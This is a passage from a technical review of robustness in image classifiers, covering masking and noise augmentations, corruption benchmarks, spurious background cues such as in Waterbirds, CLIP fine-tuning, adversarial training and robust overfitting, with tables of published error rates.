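where *A* is a large random sample of the operations that the augmentation produces, and *c* ranges over versions of the corruption. The formula uses the closest operation, not the average one, because a few similar examples can be enough. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

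They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so methods that produced images more like a corruption generally did better on it. Patch Gaussian was close to the noise corruptions, as expected, but also to glass blur, which swaps neighbouring pixels at random. The benchmark classes glass blur as a blur, so Lopes and colleagues' results "without noise" still include it.

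Mintun and colleagues then built new test sets, ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar. Each contains the ten of 30 candidate corruptions that differ most from the original benchmark by a similar measure. They set the severities so that an ordinary network makes about as many errors on each new set as on the original. The table gives error rates.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar |
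|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | 27.0% | 27.1% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 19.4% | 21.0% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 17.0% | 23.8% |

Patch Gaussian's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 8.8 to 1.1 points on ImageNet and from 10.0 to 3.3 points on CIFAR-10. AugMix, which combines several kinds of operation, kept more of its advantage on both datasets.

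Even Patch Gaussian's remaining advantage depends on noise. One of the ten new corruptions is a fine speckle called blue noise, which Mintun and colleagues admit is similar in concept to impulse noise. On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian lowered error on blue noise from 42.9% to 9.0%. Average error on the other nine corruptions was 25.5% with Patch Gaussian and 25.4% without it. Patch Gaussian helped with some of the nine, such as thin lines, but raised error from 42.9% to 59.5% on chromatic aberration, where the colour channels no longer line up. On ImageNet, average error excluding blue noise and a checkerboard corruption was 57.2% with Patch Gaussian and 57.4% with ordinary training.

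Patch Gaussian is therefore a good way to protect a CIFAR network against noise without losing clean accuracy, but there is little evidence that it makes networks robust to unknown kinds of image damage.

### Noise in some epochs instead of some pixels

More recent experiments support the distinction between deleting pixels and adding noise. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) adds noise to whole images, but only in one epoch after every five clean ones. The network therefore regularly trains on intact detail, much as it does with the clean part of a Patch Gaussian image. The method also scales the updates in noisy epochs to 40% of the size of recent clean ones, so that the noisy images do not dominate training.

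The following are error rates for a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Corrupted, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.7% | 52.6% | 47.1% |
| Interleaved Gaussian noise | 24.9% | 47.5% | 43.2% |
| Cutout | 24.9% | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| Cutout and Gaussian noise | 24.9% | 47.9% | 43.4% |
| Cutout and impulse noise | 24.3% | 49.1% | 42.5% |
| AugMix | 25.2% | 36.9% | 34.6% |
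| AugMix and Gaussian noise | 24.9% | 35.3% | 33.9% |

Cutout again improved clean accuracy but left corruption error unchanged, because small improvements on other corruptions offset a rise of about three points on noise. Adding noisy epochs to Cutout lowered corruption error by 4.7 points with Gaussian noise and 3.5 with impulse noise. Excluding the noise corruptions, the improvement was still about three to four points. Adding noisy epochs to AugMix lowered the error much less.

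Whole-image noise need not reduce clean accuracy if the network also trains on enough clean images. Kireev and colleagues also got better results with noise in half of the images than in all of them. By contrast, *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that small amounts of whole-image noise help under noisy conditions, but higher intensities reduce accuracy.

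Wiemann and colleagues also derive what weak Gaussian noise does to the training objective. If $H_{ii}$ is the curvature of the loss as colour value *i* changes, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x + \delta)\big] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}$$

The noise penalises networks whose loss has a steep upward curve around the training images. Although the paper does not discuss this, the formula also implies that if each colour value falls inside the noisy square with probability *a*, the average penalty is multiplied by *a*, exactly as if the program had added weaker noise of variance *a*σ² to the whole image. Restricting weak noise to a patch should therefore only reduce the strength of the penalty. Patch Gaussian's advantage must come from noise that is too strong for the approximation to hold.

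### Patch noise combined with other augmentations

Most current training recipes combine several augmentations, so it matters how much patch noise adds to them. In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a WideResNet-28-4 five times with each of several methods. Their baseline uses flips but no crops, and their Random Erasing fills the erased rectangle with Gaussian noise. TrivialAugment applies one random operation to each image. The table gives percent accuracy on clean and corrupted images.

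| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.9 | 73.0 | 73.9 | 45.5 | 58.8 | 22.3 |
| Random Erasing | 94.9 | 74.2 | 75.7 | 47.8 | 60.5 | 20.8 |
| Whole-image noise | 91.7 | 83.3 | 68.9 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 23.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 94.3 | 81.4 | 73.7 | 55.3 | 58.3 | 23.2 |
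| TrivialAugment | 96.4 | 86.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 31.7 |
| TrivialAugment and Random Erasing | 96.6 | 87.5 | 80.7 | 64.4 | 66.3 | 31.4 |
| TrivialAugment and Patch Gaussian | 96.3 | 91.0 | 79.6 | 68.8 | 65.6 | 32.2 |

On the CIFAR sets, Patch Gaussian raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 10 points when used alone and by 4 to 5 points when added to TrivialAugment. It kept clean accuracy within half a point of the baseline, but lowered it by 0.9 points when added to TrivialAugment on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, its effect on corrupted images was about the size of the variation between runs. Siedel and colleagues suspect that their patch settings suit CIFAR better.

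Random Erasing slightly improved accuracy on corrupted CIFAR images and slightly reduced it on Tiny-ImageNet. The gains conflict only slightly with the earlier Cutout results, because Random Erasing fills the erased areas with noise. The baseline also doesn't use crops, so any extra augmentation has more room to help.

*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, draws on a million synthetic images from a generative model for extra training data. The researchers repaint a share of both the synthetic and original images in the styles of paintings. They suspect that synthetic images have realistic shapes but flawed textures, so replacing the textures should remove the flaw. They also apply TrivialAugment. In the table, "patch noise" excludes the types of noise in the test sets, and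 each figure comes from the best of three runs.

| Training | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.4 | 48.1 | 46.7 | 62.0 | 24.7 | 31.0 |
| Random Erasing | 80.3 | 48.8 | 52.3 | 64.6 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Random Erasing and patch noise | 79.0 | 62.4 | 55.9 | 63.9 | 27.5 | 33.3 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9 | 65.0 | 58.6 | 68.0 | 39.6 | 37.4 |
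| TrivialAugment, Random Erasing and patch noise | 81.8 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 69.2 | 40.3 | 38.9 |
| Stylized synthetic images and TrivialAugment | 82.4 | 71.1 | 61.6 | 73.1 | 49.3 | 44.7 |
| The same with Random Erasing and patch noise | 81.3 | 72.9 | 62.7 | 71.8 | 48.4 | 43.3 |

Adding patch noise to Random Erasing raised accuracy by 13.6 points on CIFAR-100-C but only 3.6 on CIFAR-100-C-bar, whose corruptions are dissimilar to those in CIFAR-100-C. This agrees with Mintun and colleagues' result, even though the training noise and test noise were of different types.

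Random Erasing shows the opposite pattern, gaining 0.7 points on CIFAR-100-C and 5.7 on CIFAR-100-C-bar. About half of the 5.7-point gain matches the improvement on clean images. The rest may come from corruptions such as checkerboards and lines, which cover parts of the image much as a mask does. If so, masking also helps mainly with damage that resembles it, and it has a reputation for not helping with corruptions partly because of which corruptions the standard benchmark includes.

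The full pipeline is hardly better on CIFAR-100 than the much simpler combination of TrivialAugment, Random Erasing and patch noise, but on Tiny-ImageNet it is 9 points better on corrupted images and 4 points better on clean ones. Adding erasing and patch noise to the pipeline helps with corruptions on CIFAR-100 but reduces all three measures on Tiny-ImageNet. Siedel and colleagues always add the two together at this stage, so it is unclear which one causes the drop. Adding Mixup and CutMix instead lowers accuracy on clean and corrupted images on all three datasets they used. Repainting makes each epoch take more than two and a half times as long.

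These experiments use small images, but the standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, can also overstate the robustness of newer methods on full-size photographs. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) modifies a network during training to favour internal signals that change little when an image is corrupted. Adding this method to an AugMix-trained ResNet-50 lowered mCE from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but raised it from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar, which uses dissimilar corruptions. Mixup alone lowered the mCE of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 5.0 points on ImageNet-C and by 8.0 on ImageNet-C-bar.

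## Backgrounds, spurious cues and natural shifts

A classifier can also fail on a clear, undamaged photograph if it has learned to recognise the background instead of the object. A standard test of this is Waterbirds, a dataset whose makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, give the number of training images in each group:

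| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that ignored the bird and used only the background would correctly classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. The other 5% provide little training signal for learning about the birds themselves. The background is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in training but may not do so later. On test images divided equally among the four groups, this network would be right half the time and would misclassify every waterbird on land.

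Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group that the network classifies least accurately. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 97.0%, with the groups weighted as in training, and a worst-group accuracy of 63.7%.

### Which part the mask hides

If a mask hides the water in a photograph of a duck, the network can lower its loss only by recognising the duck. If the mask hides the duck instead and the label is still "waterbird", the network can learn only from the water and comes to rely on it more.

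Because a bird is compact and its background surrounds it, Cutout's random square can easily cover the whole bird but will rarely cover all the water. CutMix has a similar problem, because a pasted piece of water still counts towards the label "waterbird". But CutMix also puts pieces of ducks on land, which should weaken the link between water and that label.

The theories of why masking raises clean accuracy do not establish whether it makes a network rely more or less on the background. In Oh and Yun's rare-feature theory, the network memorises noise that is unrelated to the label, whereas a background such as water predicts the label quite well. In Li and colleagues' theory, hiding one feature makes the network learn another, which could as easily be the background as part of the animal, such as its tail.

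### Masked images as counterfactuals

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, avoid giving a masked image its original label. They start from CLIP, which compares photographs with short descriptions of the classes and can therefore classify ImageNet images without being trained on them. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy there but lowers it on shifted test sets. They attribute this drop to spurious cues. If all the red admiral butterflies in the fine-tuning images sit on flowers, the network may start to use the flowers to identify the butterflies.

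Their method makes altered images in which the butterfly and the flowers no longer go together. They call these counterfactuals, since each shows how the picture might have looked if one part had been different. For each training image, the program does the following:

1. Compute a class activation map, which scores each patch by how much it contributes to the network's output for the correct label.
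2. Choose the patches to mask. One version takes those that score above a threshold, which mostly show the object. Another takes those below it, which mostly show the context, and a third takes a random share.
3. Either drop these patches, replace them with the patches at the same positions in one other image, or draw a separate image for each replacement.
4. Show the altered image both to the network and to a frozen copy of the original CLIP, and penalise the difference between their internal features.
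5. Show the network the whole image too, and train it on the label as usual.

The loss is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(g(f(x)),\, y\big) + \beta \cdot \mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat f(x_{cf}),\, f(x_{cf})\big)$$

where *f* turns an image into features, *g* turns features into class probabilities, $\hat f$ is the frozen CLIP, $x_{cf}$ is the altered image, and MSE is the mean squared difference. The weight β is 30.

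Suppose the program replaces the butterfly with part of a bus. The network is then trained to match the features that the original CLIP produces for this picture, not to label it a red admiral. Those features presumably have little to do with butterflies, so if the flowers still make the network respond as it would to a butterfly, the second term of the loss is large.

Replacing the masked patches matters because the masks leave part of the object visible. At one intermediate threshold, they covered an average of 25% of the image but only 48% of the object. If the program just dropped those patches, both networks might still recognise the object from what was left, and there would be no disagreement between them to learn from.

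The table shows accuracy in percent for a CLIP vision transformer, ViT-B/32. Accuracies for the fine-tuned versions that match CLIP's features are averages of three runs. "Replaced" means that the masked patches were filled with patches from one other image.

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Mean of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
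| None (original CLIP) | 63.4 | 55.9 | 69.3 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 31.4 | 48.7 |
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 64.7 | 57.0 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 20.0 | 44.2 |
| Matching CLIP on whole images | 76.9 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 | 29.8 | 51.3 |
| Matching, random patches dropped | 77.5 | 66.9 | 66.4 | 45.7 | 46.5 | 30.8 | 51.2 |
| Matching, object patches dropped | 77.7 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 46.2 | 46.8 | 31.5 | 51.9 |
| Matching, random patches replaced | 77.6 | 67.1 | 69.0 | 46.4 | 47.8 | 33.4 | 52.7 |
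| Matching, context patches replaced | 77.2 | 66.9 | 68.8 | 46.5 | 47.8 | 32.9 | 52.6 |
| Matching, object patches replaced | 77.5 | 67.1 | 69.7 | 46.9 | 48.0 | 33.8 | 53.1 |

The best version is 8.9 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on the shifted sets. Matching CLIP's features on whole images, without masking, accounts for 7.1 of those points, and masking adds the other 1.8. Masking also raises clean accuracy by 0.6 points, so here it improves accuracy on both clean and shifted images, though not by much.

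Masking improves accuracy most on ImageNet-A (4.0 points) and ObjectNet (2.7 points). ObjectNet shows objects against new backgrounds, so its gain is consistent with masking weakening the reliance on backgrounds. However, replacing random patches or context patches raises ObjectNet accuracy by almost as much, 2.5 points, which suggests that the choice of which part of the image to replace matters little. The replacement content matters more, since replacing random patches improves the mean by 1.4 points while dropping them does not improve it.

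WiSE-FT, a much simpler method that uses no masks, performs nearly as well. It averages the parameters of the original CLIP and an ordinarily fine-tuned CLIP, and in Xiao and colleagues' comparison it reached 76.6% on ImageNet and 52.4% on the shifted sets. With ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP that uses smaller patches, the masked method scored 63.3% on the shifted sets and WiSE-FT scored 63.0%.

### Masked pretraining and unfamiliar domains

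BEIT is a vision transformer pretrained without labels to predict the contents of hidden image patches. In 2025, *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* examined whether BEIT performs better than other networks at domain generalisation, which means handling unfamiliar kinds of images.

The experiments fine-tune BEIT on three datasets that mix several styles. One of them, PACS, has 9,991 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. A segmentation model locates the object in each test image, and a program hides 25%, 50% or 75% of the object with a grid. BEIT kept an accuracy of 94% on PACS and 87% on Office-Home, which has 65 classes, and beat other networks by up to 37%. These figures evidently do not hold for every mask, since accuracy dropped by 68% with external grids and by 22% with internal ones. The paper attributes the larger drop to damage to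 the object's shape.

This result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar domains than the title suggests. The test images are a held-out fifth of every style, so BEIT had already trained on paintings and sketches. Only the grid of hidden squares was new, and it resembles the masks in BEIT's pretraining. The result is therefore mostly evidence about occlusion. BEIT also differs from the models it was compared with in more than masking.

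Liu and colleagues provide a better test, although it was not their main question. They fine-tuned the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16, after different kinds of pretraining. MAE learns by reconstructing hidden patches, MoCo learns without labels or reconstruction, and supervised pretraining uses labels. On DomainNet, they trained on five styles and tested on the sixth, so the test style was new. The table gives scores in percent, and higher is better.

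| Test | MAE | MoCo | Supervised | Supervised, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 81.7 | 84.7 | 76.3 | 88.5 |
| Satellite images, worst region | 39.1 | 36.2 | 34.5 | 37.9 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 93.7 | 89.9 | 90.1 | 93.9 |
| Animals at new camera sites (F1 score) | 28.4 | 34.0 | 38.9 | 39.0 |
| DomainNet, new style | 43.6 | 47.5 | 47.7 | 47.4 |

Among the three networks pretrained on the usual 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, the one trained on masked images is best on satellite images and tissue slides, and worst on animals and DomainNet. Liu and colleagues suggest that reconstructing patches works well for images full of small details, while pictures of a single object need the more abstract features learned from labels. On this evidence, masked pretraining does not make networks better at new domains in general, and on DomainNet it lowered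 the score by about four points.

### Masking the background of test images

If backgrounds mislead a network, one could hide them at test time without changing its training. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, tried this on a large CLIP model without fine-tuning it. Their program groups the patches of each test image by similarity, identifies which group is the object, blanks out the rest, and processes only half of the patches to save computation. They compared it with FastV, which also keeps half the patches but chooses them by how much attention they receive from the network, without blanking any out.

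| Dataset | Whole image | Background masked | FastV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.8% | 67.3% | 59.3% |
| UrbanCars | 22.8% | 40.3% | 26.2% |
| CelebA | 79.6% | 64.7% | 75.6% |
| MetaShifts | 86.7% | 52.2% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet-9 | 87.5% | 26.3% | 85.3% |
| OxfordPets | 52.6% | 0.0% | 52.6% |
| Caltech101 | 22.2% | 0.0% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet-D | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These are worst-group accuracies, and for the last three datasets the groups are the classes. Masking helped a lot on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, where the misleading cue is the scenery. It hurt on CelebA, a set of portraits where the misleading cue is the person's gender and is therefore in the face. It also severely reduced accuracy on four of the other five datasets. Accuracy averaged over all eight datasets fell from 79.9% to 48.2%.

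Much of this comes from the blanking itself, not just from having fewer patches. On CelebA, dropping background patches without blanking any pixels gave 74.9%, while blanking without dropping patches gave 65.2%. On UrbanCars, the same two versions gave 29.0% and 39.3%, so most of the benefit there also came from blanking.

Zawish and Davy propose a score to predict whether masking will help. It measures how much better the background patches match a general description, such as "a photo of a bird", than the object's patches do, and they recommend masking if it is positive. They report the right prediction for seven of the eight datasets, but one of the seven is ImageNet-D, where accuracy is zero either way, and without it the result is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.063). The way they decide which patches are the object is also a problem. Where they expect the background to mislead,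 they treat the group that matches the description less well as the object, and for CelebA they reverse the rule. As described, this seems to fix the sign of the score before they measure it.

Another of their results supports the underlying idea better. When they kept the half of the patches that best matched the description, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 50.8% to 18.5%. CLIP apparently does score water as more bird-like than some of the birds, at least in this dataset.

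None of this tests masking as a training method. The model had not trained on these blanked images, so the blank areas themselves may have caused some of the damage. A network trained with Cutout might handle them better.

### Why adversarial training can strengthen a spurious cue

It would be natural to expect adversarial training to reduce the reliance on spurious cues, since many people have blamed such cues for the success of attacks. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found the opposite. They first studied a linear model that predicts a number from core features, which determine it, and spurious features, which are merely correlated with them. For a model with weights θ, they prove that the average loss under the worst attack of radius ε is

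$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1 \sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary mean squared error, $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$. The important term is the last one, which penalises large weights. The measure of their size depends on the attack. It is the largest single weight for an L1 attack (which limits the sum of the changes), the root of the summed squares for L2, and the sum of the absolute weights for L∞.

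A small example, which is not from the paper, shows the consequence. Suppose that in training both the object feature and the background feature always equal the number to predict. A model that uses only the object and a model that gives each feature half the weight then make the same perfect predictions, but an attacker can move their outputs by different amounts:

| Weights on object and background | L1 attack | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
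|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | ε | ε | ε |
| ½ and ½ | 0.5ε | 0.71ε | ε |

Using the background makes the model safer under an L1 or L2 limit, because the attacker must divide the budget between the two features. It offers no advantage under an L∞ limit, where the attacker can change both features by the full ε, unless the background feature is larger. If that feature equals three times the number to predict, the model can use it alone with a weight of one third, and the attack moves the output by only ε/3 under any of the limits.

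The protection lasts only while the background keeps its usual relation to the object. If the background feature changes sign, the model with equal weights predicts zero for everything, while the model that uses only the object is still right.

Moayeri and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. With L1 and L2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights grew with the attack radius. With L∞ attacks, it grew only when the spurious features had a larger scale. When the researchers then disturbed the correlation, models trained on all features lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core ones.

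The result fits Tsipras and colleagues' example, where adversarial training kept the one feature that the attack could not reverse and discarded the weak ones. The training objective does not require the surviving feature to belong to the object. A broad stretch of water is plausibly such a cue, since a small change to each pixel can hardly make it look like a forest.

Moayeri and colleagues also tested 20 networks trained with PGD under L2 or L∞ limits on five sets of photographs, including ObjectNet and Waterbirds. The adversarially trained networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did, and the effect was stronger for L2, as the theory predicts. This evidence from real photographs matters more here than the linear model. They also found that a spurious cue can raise adversarial accuracy as long as the cue still holds in the test images, so a network that scores well under attack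 on ordinary test photographs may owe part of its score to the backgrounds.

### When adversarial perturbations weaken the cue

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) looked for exceptions. In their model, each example has a label of +1 or −1, a core feature and a spurious feature. Each feature is normally distributed around a positive or negative mean. The core feature's mean always has the same sign as the label, while the spurious feature's mean has the same sign with probability ζ. They call a feature more separable if its two possible means are further apart relative to its spread, which makes it easier to classify by.

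Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes at every step, so the analysis uses a two-stage procedure instead. The first stage fits a linear classifier to clean data. The second stage shifts every training example by ε in the direction that hurts this classifier most, and fits a second classifier to the shifted data. The two classifiers are then compared on test data where the spurious feature matches the label only half the time.

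L∞ perturbations improved accuracy on this test when bias was moderate, meaning that the spurious feature often failed to match the label, and they did so over a wide range of separabilities. When bias was strong, they improved accuracy if the core feature was more separable than the spurious one, but lowered it if the spurious feature was more separable. L2 perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy in any of these situations.

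A short calculation, again not from the paper, suggests why. An L∞ attack moves both features by the same amount towards the wrong class, which removes a larger share of the weaker signal. The spurious feature's average signal is its mean multiplied by 2ζ − 1, because the mismatched examples cancel some of the matched ones. In a least-squares classifier, its relative weight falls whenever it loses a larger share than the core feature. With ε = 0.1:

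| Core mean | Spurious mean | ζ | Average spurious signal | Share lost, core | Share lost, spurious | Reliance on the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 10% | 25% | falls |
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.8 | 10% | 6% | rises |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 5% | 11% | falls |

An L2 attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight in the first classifier. With this attack, the same calculation gives a higher reliance on the spurious feature in all three rows.

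In Waterbirds, 95% of landbirds are on land and 95% of waterbirds are on water, which corresponds to the strong bias in the last two rows. With that bias, adversarial training would help only if landbirds and waterbirds were easier to tell apart than land and water, which seems unlikely.

Wang and colleagues confirmed their results with a linear classifier on synthetic data, including standard adversarial training with a new attack at each step. They did not test photographs, and they point out that nobody has a good way to measure separability in them. The paper therefore shows that adversarial training need not strengthen spurious cues, but it gives little help in predicting whether it will on a particular dataset.

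### From synthetic damage to natural shifts

Most of the evidence for and against masking comes from corruption benchmarks, so it matters whether gains there carry over to natural shifts in photographs. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, 86 of which used a robustness method such as adversarial training or special augmentation. Most of these methods gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, meaning the networks did no better than expected from their clean accuracy.

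Adversarial training was a partial exception. One test scores a network on its worst frame within a short stretch of video, where neighbouring frames look almost the same to people. The adversarially trained networks scored 6.7 points higher than predicted from their clean accuracy on one video dataset and 4.9 points higher on another. But the prediction was low because their clean accuracy was low. Those based on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary ResNet-50s on the first dataset and 0.7 points less accurate on the second.

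The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but the gains were modest. Three of the best examples had an effective robustness of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points, and the effective robustness of one network trained on 300 million images was slightly negative.

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They trained over 100,000 models with 26 methods and report that a method which helps with one kind of shift tends to help with others. Much of the disagreement probably arises because they compare accuracy under shift without correcting for clean accuracy, and the augmentations they tested also helped when there was no shift.

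Their detailed results support transfer less strongly than their summary does. The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18, with and without pretraining on ImageNet. For the controlled datasets, the researchers created the shifts by choosing which images to train on. The real-world datasets are the animal, satellite and tissue images that Liu and colleagues also used. ADA adds adversarially altered images to the training set.

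| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.43 | 81.53 | 53.91 | 61.64 |
| AugMix | 68.99 | 83.15 | 51.99 | 68.09 |
| AutoAugment | 69.65 | 85.85 | 52.15 | 70.29 |
| ADA | 62.98 | 80.20 | 52.88 | 69.71 |

AugMix more than halved corruption error on CIFAR-10 in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments. In this comparison, it raised accuracy on the real-world datasets by more than six points with pretraining. Without pretraining, it lowered accuracy by about two points, which is within the uncertainty of these figures. So even a method with some of the best results on synthetic corruptions did not reliably improve accuracy on real-world data. Neither this comparison nor Liu and colleagues' includes Cutout, CutMix or another method that masks training images during fine-tuning. Masking does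 not improve corruption error, but Heo and colleagues' MaskSub and Xiao and colleagues' method both raised accuracy on naturally shifted photographs. The corruption benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to whether masking will help or hurt under natural shifts.

### Masking compared with pretraining

The same studies allow a rough comparison of the effects of masking and pretraining. Each row shows how much one decision changed accuracy, with the rest of the setup as constant as the published results allow.

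| Decision | Test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Replace patches while matching CLIP's features | Five shifted ImageNet sets | +1.8 |
| Match CLIP's features during fine-tuning | Five shifted ImageNet sets | +7.1 |
| Use CLIP ViT-B/16 instead of ViT-B/32, with masking in both | Five shifted ImageNet sets | +10.2 |
| Pretrain a ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Controlled shifts | +19.1 |
| Pretrain a ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Real-world shifts | +7.7 |
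| Pretrain a ViT on 14.2 million images, not 1.3 million | Waterbirds, worst group | +12.2 |
| Pretrain a ViT on 14.2 million images, not 1.3 million | DomainNet, new style | −0.3 |

Starting from a good pretrained model and not damaging it in later training usually matters several times as much for robustness as masking does. Xiao and colleagues' results are the most direct evidence, because both effects were measured on the same network and test images. The other rows use different datasets and measures, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

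More pretraining data does not always help, as the last row shows. The benefit also depends on the network. The larger dataset raised ResNet-50's score by 8.9 points on DomainNet but only 2.2 on Waterbirds, while the vision transformer showed the opposite pattern. As with corruptions, some of the apparent robustness may come from having already seen similar images in pretraining, such as birds on unusual backgrounds or sketches and paintings.

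Most people download a pretrained model and can easily add masking, so they don't really have to choose between the two. On Waterbirds, though, the training method can matter as much as the choice of pretrained model. Liu and colleagues also tested GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the groups that the network currently gets wrong. It raised worst-group accuracy from 76.3% to 87.0% for the transformer pretrained on the smaller dataset, almost as much as pretraining on the larger dataset did. Unlike masking, GroupDRO requires someone to label the background of every training image.

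## Using masking inside adversarial training

Masking and adversarial training fail on different tests, so combining them is an obvious idea. However, most studies that combine them use masking only to improve adversarial training, and they measure accuracy on clean and adversarial images, not on occluded ones.

### Why masking alone does not stop an attack

Random masks almost never resemble the changes that an attacker searches for, so training on masked images does little to make a network resist them. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, masking leaves the best classifier unchanged and just as easy to attack. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) tested several kinds of augmentation and found that improving ordinary classification does not always lower the risk under attack.

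Training that protects a network well against corruptions can still leave it with almost no protection against adversarial attacks. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists a CIFAR-10 network by Kireev and colleagues that was built to withstand corruptions. It classifies 94.8% of clean images correctly, but only 0.2% of attacked ones.

A better score against FGSM, the one-step attack, is weak evidence of protection. Suppose an attacker may raise one colour value by up to 8, and the loss peaks at +4, where the network gives a wrong label, but is lower again at +8. FGSM jumps to +8 and finds no error. PGD takes smaller steps, so it reaches the peak and finds the error. Training that gives the loss this shape raises accuracy under FGSM without removing the error. This may be why CutMix did better than ordinary training under FGSM on ImageNet. Cutout did worse than ordinary training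 even under FGSM on CIFAR-100.

### Robust overfitting

Masking might help with robust overfitting, a problem in adversarial training that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) describe in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually improves or holds steady until the end. In adversarial training, they found that accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through and then falls, while the loss on attacked training images continues to improve. On CIFAR-10, the peak comes shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate is first reduced.

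The table converts their error rates under PGD into accuracies, in percent.

| Dataset | Attack limit | Best during training | End of training | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |
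| ImageNet | L2, 76/255 | 37.0 | 5.2 | 31.8 |

The figures in the "best" column are slightly optimistic because the best epoch was chosen using the test images, but that can't explain drops of this size.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the parameters from the epoch with the highest adversarial accuracy on held-out images. With early stopping, plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 did as well as TRADES, which researchers had considered a substantial advance. The published TRADES result also came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its adversarial accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

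Augmentation is a standard remedy for ordinary overfitting, so they also tried Cutout and Mixup on top of the usual padding and cropping. Both reduced robust overfitting to some extent, but training to the end with either one did no better than early stopping with crops alone. Adding early stopping to these methods brought little further improvement, except when they used extra unlabelled images. OODRobustBench lists one of their early-stopped networks with 85.3% clean accuracy and 53.5% adversarial accuracy.

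### Averaging the parameters

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, got a much better result by combining augmentation with weight averaging. Alongside the parameters θ, the program keeps a running average θ′ and updates it after every training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1 - \tau)\,\theta$$

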